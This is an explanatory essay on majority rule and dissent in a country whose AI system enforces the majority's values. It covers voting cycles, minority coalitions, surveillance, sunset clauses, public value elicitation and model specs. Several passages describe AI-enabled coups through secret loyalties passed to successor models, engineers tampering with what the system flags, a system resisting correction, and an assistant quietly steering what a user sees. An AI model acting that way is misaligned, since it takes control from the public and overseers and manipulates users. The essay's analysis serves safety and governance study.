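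| Renters | Housing | Hospitals | Schools |

Suppose pensioners, parents and renters are equal in number. Pensioners and renters prefer hospitals to schools, pensioners and parents prefer schools to housing, and parents and renters prefer housing to hospitals. Every option loses to another by two to one, so a system built to do what most people want has no right answer. Ingham (2013) notes that social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, seems to make the demand to follow the majority incoherent in some situations. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If hospitals face schools first and the winner then faces housing, housing wins.

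Pluralists, who think democracy works best when people belong to many overlapping groups, have long said that the overlaps keep a country stable. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), the political scientist Nicholas Miller pointed out that voting theorists regarded essentially the same patterns as a source of instability. He argued that unstable results can protect losers, because a group that loses today can hope to split the winning side later and so has a reason to keep accepting the rules.

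A proof in Miller (1992), *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, supports the argument. Someone who lost the vote on every pair of options would rank all the options in the opposite order to the majority. One person's ranking cannot go in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), so the majority's could not either. So when the majority's preferences do go in a circle, nobody loses every vote.

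Such circles seem to be uncommon. Feld and Grofman report in *Partial single peakedness* that researchers who observed a wide variety of real decisions found very few, though some may go undetected. But Miller shows that a country can have no permanent losers even when the majority's ranking is perfectly orderly, so the protection does not require an exact circle.

A rule that made the AI system's instructions hard to change could remove this protection. If 70% of voters had to agree to any change, whichever of the three options was adopted first would stay in force, even though two-thirds of the country preferred a particular alternative.

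### Coalitions of minorities

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that majorities rule. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he argued that most voters have no strong opinion on most policies, so politicians build support from smaller groups that each care intensely about something. On his account, a democracy differs from a dictatorship mainly because many minorities influence its government instead of one.

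Miller's later paper shows how such groups could defeat two popular policies at once. Suppose the country also splits 70/30 on whether the state should fund religious schools. Let r measure how far the same people are on the winning side of both questions, with r = 0 if the two are unrelated:

- In the majority on both: 0.49 + r
- In the minority on both: 0.09 + r
- In the majority on one and the minority on the other: 0.42 − 2r

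If views on the two questions were unrelated (r = 0), a party that took the minority's side on both could win 51% of the vote, made up of the 9% of people in the minority on both questions and the 42% in the minority on only one. To reach 51%, it would need everyone in this mixed group to care more about the question they were losing than the one they were winning, which is a demanding condition. With three unrelated questions there would be more room for deals, because about 66% of people would be in the minority on at least one.

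An AI system that polled people on each question separately and enforced each majority's choice would miss such deals. It would keep both policies because each has 70% support, although 51% of people would rather reverse both than keep both. The 3 million opponents of assisted dying could no longer get what they want by offering their votes on another issue. To preserve that option, designers would have to ask people what they would trade as well as what they prefer.

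Money can also split a majority. If the 7 million shared $70 billion a year from AI among themselves, each would get $10,000. The 3 million could offer 2.5 million of them $15,000 each to change sides and still keep about $10,800 each. The 4.5 million people left out could then make a better offer to some members of the new majority. A majority that expected this might decide to share the money with everyone from the start.

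### One division that decides every vote

These protections fail when the same people lose every time. In the example above, if r is more than 0.01, the coalition of minorities cannot reach half the vote. At r = 0.21, its highest possible value, the same 3 million lose on both questions and nobody has anything to trade. Miller describes the extreme case as two blocs with exactly opposite preferences, so every member of the larger bloc wins every vote. Northern Ireland under the unionists came close to this.

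Competition between parties within the majority does not necessarily help the minority. In Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, about 70% of people in the 1950s were Sinhalese, and most of the rest were Tamils. By the 1956 election both main Sinhalese parties wanted Sinhala to be the only official language. The winner, Solomon Bandaranaike, agreed a compromise with Tamil leaders in 1957, but the opposition campaigned against it and he abandoned it the next year. In 1965 the former opposition, now in government, made a similar deal, and Bandaranaike's old party attacked it. The governing party lost almost every election between 1956 and 1977, yet the Tamils gained little from the changes of government. A civil war lasted from 1983 to 2009.

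AI could lead a country to divide along more similar lines on different issues. An assistant that knows a woman opposes assisted dying might guess her views on taxes and schools, and show her what other opponents of assisted dying think about those issues. Over the years she might come to agree with them on everything. Covert remarks from chatbots change few minds, but here the assistant would only need to keep selecting what she sees, without arguing for anything.

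An AI system could also help new coalitions form by surveying millions of people about what they care about most and finding trades that no party organiser would have noticed. Hungarians who agreed on little except removing Fidesz united in 2026, but they needed an unusual politician and a weak economy. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. The government in the country of 10 million has a reason to prefer closer alignment, because its majority is safest when voters think about only one division.

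### Why supporters might limit the majority's power

Few of the 7 million would be in the majority on every question. On ten unrelated questions that each split 70/30, the average person would win seven and lose three. If the winners could use AI to silence the losers each time, that person would be better off under a ban on silencing as long as being silenced hurt them more than about 2.3 times (7/3) as much as silencing others helped them. Being silenced probably would hurt that much for anyone with strong convictions.

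People also change. If 1% of the majority's members changed their minds each year, a 30-year-old supporter would have about a one-in-three chance of becoming a dissenter by age 70. Illness, a new religion or a child's marriage might change a supporter's interests sooner.

Some evidence suggests that politicians reason this way. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia and argued that parties give courts more power when they expect to lose elections, as a kind of insurance. In Taiwan, where one party was dominant, the court started out weaker than in South Korea, where several parties had a realistic chance of winning.

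Ginsburg's theory also implies that the insurance becomes less attractive as a majority becomes more secure. A government that believed AI would keep it in power would have little reason to accept limits in return for protection it never expected to need. An accurate AI forecast could also make individuals less willing to protect the minority, if it showed that they were very unlikely to join it. A majority is therefore most likely to accept limits before anyone knows how well the AI system works or whom it will favour.

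Self-interest might not produce the right limits either. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes rules that protect individuals, such as the US Bill of Rights, from rules that protect ethnic or religious groups, local majorities, or minorities that are already powerful. Supporters who feared for their savings might ban the confiscation of property but leave the government free to read everyone's messages.

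### Dissenters with their own AI

The 3 million could use AI too. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that easier access to knowledge could shift power towards citizens, who could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Dissenters could also use AI to translate leaflets, test their arguments against the best replies and draft legal appeals. Volunteers who could never have afforded lawyers might challenge every false alarm from the surveillance system. But the government could reject appeals just as quickly, so they would work only if independent judges read them.

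AI seems to help dissenters persuade people more than it helps them hide from the police. Cevallos argues in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* that the technology need not favor tyrants if activists learn to use it. But *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organize anonymously. It gives the example of Xinjiang, where China monitors the Uyghur population with biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. Secret groups have always been fragile. If each of 20 members has an independent 5% chance of giving the group away, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

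Whether AI offsets the majority's advantage depends partly on who controls the computing power. A large gap in computing power may matter little for persuasion. The largest persuasion experiment suggests that a model trained with 1,000 times more compute might shift opinions only about 5 points more on a 100-point scale. But watching 10 million people takes far more computing power than making an argument, and a government that owned the data centres could also cut off dissenters' access to them.

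Access to the best models can disappear quickly. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) recounts how a US export-control order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut off the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A government could use the same kind of power against dissidents, although this order was not aimed at them.

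Dissenters would be safer with models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Even a model that runs on a laptop can be persuasive, but larger models need expensive servers that the police could find, and the government could require a licence to own the chips these servers use. Dissenters could probably keep an AI that wrote and argued well, but not one that could match thousands of government agents working at once.

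Much also depends on what assistants may refuse to do. If the 70% banned unregistered meetings, an assistant that refused requests as readily as the models Pattison and colleagues tested might not help the 3 million hold one. An assistant with more discretion might help them, and might also refuse to give the police a list of attendees. But a government could train its own model to refuse the dissenters and obey the police, and ban all other models.

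### The people who run the system

Seven million people cannot operate an AI system themselves, so they would depend on ministers, managers and engineers, who might have different goals. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) examines the same problem for dictators, who have usually chosen loyal subordinates over capable ones because capable ones are more dangerous. AI seems to let dictators avoid this trade-off by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them. China's "Zero Trust" system, for example, compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

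Gunitsky writes in his account of the article that the ruler would still need a few engineers, whose work he could not judge. They could delay a warning, change which threats the system flagged or let the system fail during a revolt. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard, which eventually auctioned off the empire. Russia's treatment of its technology workers suggests that rulers already know how much they need such people. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and exemption from military service.

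Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that rulers still depend on people to carry out repression, and those people can disobey. Both problems would shrink if robots replaced the police and AI systems maintained themselves. Gunitsky does not expect AI to run itself in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks it soon will.

A majority would be in a weaker position than a dictator, who can at least question the engineers in person. Voters would have to rely on elections and on reports that the system had helped to write. If the government chose 200 engineers at random, about 60 would be dissenters, and it would lose some of its best engineers by screening them out.

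A small country might not even employ the engineers who run its AI. According to Gunitsky, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans, and both companies are subject to American law. A majority that rented its AI this way would keep control only as long as a foreign government allowed it.

### Coups and gradual loss of control

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to seizing power, which is that a coup needs many people to cooperate. They describe three ways it could happen, each of which could occur in the country of 10 million:

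- Open loyalty: the prime minister orders that police and military robots obey the head of government personally.
- Secret loyalty: an engineer trains the system to serve someone else when the moment comes. If the system helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

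The plotters might need to control only a small part of the armed forces. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could notice the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

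Torges says the ranges are wide and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also built on gut estimates. The figures are most useful for comparing the routes. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, takes the danger from companies more seriously. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, but Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend on AI for protection. That dependence would be extremely precarious during an intelligence explosion, even if the AI did what its controllers wanted.

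A majority could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and run institutions. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The 7 million might keep voting while their votes mattered less each time. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

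The more likely operators are to take control, the less likely a majority is to rule permanently, but this should not reassure anyone worried about dissent. The surveillance and automated police that the 70% had built for use on 3 million people would work equally well on all 10 million, and former supporters who objected to the new rulers would be dissenters too. A ruler with no opinion on assisted dying might leave people who oppose it alone, but they could not stop him if he changed his mind.

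## Keeping AI value targets open to revision

The surveillance and automated police in the country of 10 million would be less dangerous if citizens could still change what the AI system served. They would need a way to do so that did not depend on the goodwill of the current majority or the engineers, and the simplest is to put an expiry date on the system's value targets.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the rule's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators support the AI system's current values, and changing those values takes 60 votes. The 55 opponents are too few to change them. If the values expired every five years and renewal took 51 votes, the same 55 could end them by voting against renewal.

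The United States has tried this with surveillance. In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, including Section 215, which let the government demand business records. When Congress renewed them in 2011, the public did not know that the government was using Section 215 to collect millions of people's phone records. Snowden revealed this in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the provisions lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with a ban on bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, after the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on a bill, but the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

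Section 702 of another surveillance law has lasted better. It lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, which also brings in messages from Americans who write to them. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for two years. Before the 2024 renewal, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote. A court had already approved another year of collection in case the law expired.

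Expiry dates helped reformers most in 2015, when they had new facts and a deadline that Congress could not ignore. At other times, legislators had more to fear from letting a law lapse before an attack than from renewing it again. If a rule faces a vote every five years and has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. In the country of 10 million, legislators might get most of their evidence about the AI system from the system itself, so they would need independent inspectors to examine it.

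A law can expire overnight, but a trained model keeps its values until somebody retrains or replaces it. The government would therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do if renewal failed.

| After the deadline, the system | How this could fail |
|---|---|
| Shuts down | Hospitals that rely on it close, so legislators renew anything |
| Carries on as before | The deadline means nothing |
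| Returns to its previous values | People who preferred those values gain by blocking a new agreement |
| Runs essential services only | Somebody has to define "essential", and the arrangement may last for years |

Running only essential services seems the best of these options. The system would keep treating patients and supplying electricity, but would stop compiling files on dissenters, trying to change anyone's mind or taking steps that nobody could undo. Madison's worry about a country left without a government would have less force. Belgium went 541 days without a newly formed government in 2010 and 2011 while caretaker ministers kept the state running. The 70% would probably want to call surveillance essential, so legislators should settle the list of essential services before they know who will benefit from it. They should also vote on surveillance separately from hospitals, so that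 nobody can threaten to close hospitals to preserve surveillance.

### Asking people again

If the old values expire, the country needs a way to choose new ones. Re-elicitation means periodically asking people what values an AI system should follow. Two AI companies have run large exercises that could serve as one round of this.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for an Anthropic chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 survived moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

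score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own principles. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. A statement supported by everyone in group A but only 70% of group B would have failed.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each set, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while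 the other model refused to answer. Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this exercise to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

The scoring rule keeps out any principle that only one group likes, whether that group is the 3 million or the 7 million. The Germantown petition against slavery would have scored close to zero. Very small minorities might not even form their own group, since a view held by 1% of the population would have about ten supporters among 1,002 participants.

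In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to particular prompts to look for changes to its Model Spec. A reasoning model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to the rankings. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as what participants wanted when someone hinted at suicide, but could not have read millions of responses. Participants disagreed with the Spec most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

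OpenAI chose among the resulting proposals in an internal review and did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users and developers cannot override. Both companies described their exercises as first attempts, and a single round cannot show whether a system would still follow the public if people really changed their minds.

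### What the companies' documents allow

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's new constitution* describes the explanation as a living document that probably contains mistakes. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing it. The blog post *Open problems with Claude's constitution* agrees that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but objects that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

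Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it, even over its ethics, reasoning that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. Revisability requires something similar, since a system that resisted correction could defeat any sunset clause. But a system that accepts correction from whoever legitimately controls it does not protect dissenters from a controller who corrects it in the wrong direction.

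To limit this danger, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the Department of Defense, where soldiers' refusals would matter most. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

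OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, in a new version published on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that a new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. The new version also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out that someone might later regret a decision, but may not treat its own forecast as the person's choice. This forbids the most dangerous use of opinion forecasts, in which an AI imposes the views of a predicted future majority on the present one.

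OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line principles" that prohibit using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life. According to Mowshowitz, these principles have not changed.

Both companies can rewrite these documents without a vote, and neither document would bind a government that trained its own model. Even if that government copied the companies' rules, the 70% could argue that their power was legitimate because they won an election, and that the AI should therefore accept their corrections.

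### When the system has shaped the people it consults

Re-elicitation becomes circular if people's answers come partly from the system under review. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that, left alone, 40% of the country would now support assisted dying, but the system still serves an old majority of 70% and draws people towards that view. The formula for a self-fulfilling forecast fits this case if T, the level of support the system was built to reflect, replaces the forecast. U is again support without the system, and k the system's influence:

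measured support = (1 − k) × U + k × T

After each survey, the government resets T to the result. At k = 0.8, the first survey finds 64% support, the second 59%, and the fifth just under 50%, so with a survey every four years the policy would lose its majority after 20 years. Losing the majority would take two surveys (8 years) at k = 0.5 and 22 surveys (88 years) at k = 0.95. At k = 1 the policy would never lose its majority, because every survey would return the answer the system had taught.

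If people get some of their opinions from elsewhere, then, circularity only delays a correction. The model holds U at 40%, but U might rise if people who had never used the system picked up its views from friends who had.

Existing exercises have mild forms of this problem. Huang and colleagues left out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had given poor answers. OpenAI applied its Spec using a model trained partly on earlier data about human preferences. For its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. That survey did not set Claude's values, but a company that used a similar survey to set its model's values would hear nothing from people who had tried the model and given it up, or had never wanted it.

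One remedy is to compare heavy users with people who have had little exposure to the system. If 75% of users supported a policy and 70% of the comparison group did, a survey of about 1,250 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference. But people who avoid AI differ from other people in many ways, which is why the Amish, for example, would make a poor comparison group for the rest of America.

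The government could solve this with a lottery, choosing some volunteers at random to receive a version of the system that gave medical and practical help but did not discuss morality or politics or choose their news. It would have to do this when the system first arrived, while there were still people it had not influenced, and record everyone's opinions beforehand. Even a well-run comparison would show only whether the system had changed people's minds, not whether it had misled them. Users of the full version might, for example, support assisted dying more because they had learned how its safeguards worked. The two groups could then exchange their reasons, and researchers could see which group's opinions changed.

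### Testimony, private spaces and licensed experiments

Surveys mostly find views that are already common. A protected input is a source of views that the AI system's overseers must keep consulting, whatever the majority prefers. One kind is a guaranteed channel for minority testimony. A random panel of 1,000 citizens has about a 63% chance of including anyone with a view held by one person in 1,000, and only about a 10% chance if the view is held by one in 10,000. People with rare objections would therefore need a right to testify without being selected.

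Dissenters would also need an answer to their objections. Three Quaker meetings considered the Germantown petition, and none of them answered its argument. A rule could require the overseers to publish every objection and reply to its argument by a fixed date. This would be a lot of work if someone used AI to send in a million fake objections. Checking that each one came from a different citizen would help, but dissenters might not want to give their names. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove someone is a citizen without revealing which one, though people would still have to trust whoever issued them.

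A guaranteed channel can also become a limit. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867, when their share of the population would have justified about 15. The number stayed at four for more than a century.

A second protected input is private space that the system may not observe, since dissenters need somewhere to talk before they are ready to testify. The secret ballot is a useful model because voters cannot give up its protection. If they could prove how they had voted, an employer could demand the proof, and anyone who refused would look guilty. Similarly, if citizens could let the system observe their homes in return for cheaper insurance, those who refused would attract suspicion. Not collecting recordings would also be safer than promising not to look at them, because a later government could break the promise. However, some people would plan crimes in private.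 Judges could authorise exceptions, but a judge who approved nearly every request would provide little protection.

Licensed experiments would let a town or a group live under a different rule for a fixed period. They involve a trade-off between using the option that looks best so far (exploiting) and trying others to learn (exploring). Suppose 1,000 towns each run a drug treatment programme every year, and the popular approach succeeds in 60% of them. Of ten unpopular approaches, nine would succeed in 40% of towns and one in 80%, but nobody knows which. A rule reserves 10% of the towns for the unpopular approaches, so each gets ten towns a year.

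| Policy | Successes a year at first | Successes a year once the best approach is known |
|---|---|---|
| Every town uses the popular approach | 600 | 600 (nobody finds it) |
| 10% of towns try unpopular approaches | 584 | 762 |

After three years, each unpopular approach has had 30 trials, and the chance that any bad one has done as well as the good one is below 1%. By then, exploring has produced 48 fewer successes than not exploring would have, but afterwards it produces 162 more a year. If all ten approaches were bad, the rule would produce 20 fewer successes every year. Over 20 years, exploring produces more successes on average if there is more than about a 13% chance that one of the ten is as good as in the example.

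The share should be fixed in advance because the majority would be tempted to cancel the rule in its first year, when it could see only the 16 lost successes. However, the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. Both sides might accept fewer overdoses as a measure of drug treatment, but excellent data from a town that tried assisted dying might not change the mind of anyone who thinks the practice is always wrong. The experiments could still test predictions, such as the fear that relatives would pressure disabled people. The people in the 40% programmes also bear the losses that everyone else learns from, so they should be volunteers who can leave.

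### How many different people should hold power

Protected inputs let minorities be heard but give them no power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 1 million people should share power if the aim is to reach one of the best possible futures. The estimate assumes that these people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

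Its main model concerns the resources of distant space. A few powerholders, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", want to use those resources in the way that is in fact best. Some "rivals" want them for something incompatible, and everyone else cares little about them. The bodhisattvas and rivals then divide the resources. If p is the proportion of bodhisattvas, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of powerholders, the expected share of the possible value is

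p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

The first part is the average result once at least one person of either type holds power, and the second is the chance that at least one does. Adding people helps until that chance is close to 1. Forethought also considers "destroyers", who could each ruin everything alone. The table assumes one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and the last column adds one destroyer per million.

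| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and gives this possibility less weight. Another of its models concerns cooperation. If each person values a shared good at a fraction m of what they would most like to buy for themselves, paying for it together makes sense for groups of at least 1/m people, or 1,000 people if m = 0.001. A further model concerns reflection. Powerholders may think better when their equals disagree with them, whereas a dictator hears mostly from flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 people. It expects some further gain up to about 10,000, because someone with rare values may notice a moral insight that everyone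 else missed.

These figures depend heavily on guesses. Forethought puts the proportion of bodhisattvas anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The estimate also assumes that, under the correct morality, each extra unit of resources is as valuable as the last, and it leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power. For such reasons, Forethought's best guess is that the right number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest. The models are more convincing about very small groups, because thousands of powerholders do better than a handful in all of them.

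A majority of 7 million could still fail this test, which depends on how much the powerholders differ from one another. If all 7 million had learned their values from the same AI, they could add little more diversity than a small committee. If the system served one fixed set of values, the number of citizens who had originally agreed to it would make no difference.

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John proposes building diversity into the alignment target. The AI would respond to everything each person values, and how strongly, so that unusual values would keep some place in the future. This works well for things people can divide, such as land or money. It is harder to apply to a single law that must cover everyone, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

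### Objections to designing for revision

Making everything revisable would also put good protections at risk. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government block discriminatory changes to election rules in places with a history of keeping Black people from voting. Congress made this power temporary and renewed it four times, most recently in 2006, when the Senate voted 98 to 0. Each renewal gave opponents a chance to end it. The sunset clause was supposed to justify that risk by prompting careful review, but it did not. Legislators last updated the formula for choosing the places in 1975, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down as out of date.

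A government could make some rules harder to change than others. Policies such as the law on assisted dying might expire every few years, while the rights to speak, meet and vote stayed in force unless large majorities of both the 7 million and the 3 million agreed to change them. This protects the means of correcting mistakes without making particular policies permanent. But like an AI that only kept the question of slavery open, this arrangement would have done little for enslaved people.

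Somebody must also decide which inputs to protect. If the majority decides, it can choose harmless critics. If groups qualify by collecting signatures and each citizen may sign once, a threshold of 100,000 would allow at most 100 groups in the country but exclude a new cause with four supporters. A threshold of 1,000 would allow up to 10,000 groups, and overseers would probably stop reading carefully. Choosing some small groups by public lottery would give new causes a chance without overwhelming the overseers, and the majority could not easily rig the draw. The lottery would also give racists and cranks a hearing. That seems tolerable for testimony, which nobody has to agree with, but not for experiments, because a town might ask to try segregation.

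In their August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib doubt that the far future needs radically new institutions. They think markets and democracy, suitably updated, are more likely than the alternatives to find good outcomes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable as the future becomes less predictable and bad policies become easier to entrench.

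They are also sceptical of value lock-in. The argument for it in *AGI and Lock-In* requires a single institution that nobody can challenge, and they point out that none has ever existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent one. They also criticise proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so the reflection would have to halt the very changes it was meant to prepare people for. If an AI did the reflecting instead, they think it should have to argue for its conclusions in public like anyone else.

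Much of this is compatible with the devices above. Liberal societies already use sunset clauses, petitions, secret ballots and local experiments, and Goldstein and Salib accept that institutions may need radical updating. For example, someone could create large numbers of AI voters to win elections, so Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AI systems' share of the vote or limiting how fast these systems can reproduce.

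Their case is weaker for a country with one permanent division. They say losers accept elections because they expect later chances to win, which the 3 million would lack. Northern Ireland held regular elections for five decades without giving nationalists such a chance. Problems are also harder to notice when the AI system under review supplies the news. And a majority can silence its own dissenters without dominating the world, though foreign competition might eventually bring it down.

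Goldstein and Salib also argue that liberal institutions would promote welfare even if values stopped improving, because markets serve selfish people too. But markets serve only those who can buy and sell. In 1850, traders bought and sold enslaved people as goods. An economy could likewise be efficient by the standards of everyone whose interests people counted, even if they gave no weight to the interests of conscious AI systems.

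One recommended safeguard against a tyrannical majority is to put some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the Bill of Rights does. Another is to change the voting rules, as the US Senate does by giving every state two seats. For much of the twentieth century, the Senate's rules protected a minority of Southern senators by letting them block civil rights bills that most of the Senate supported.
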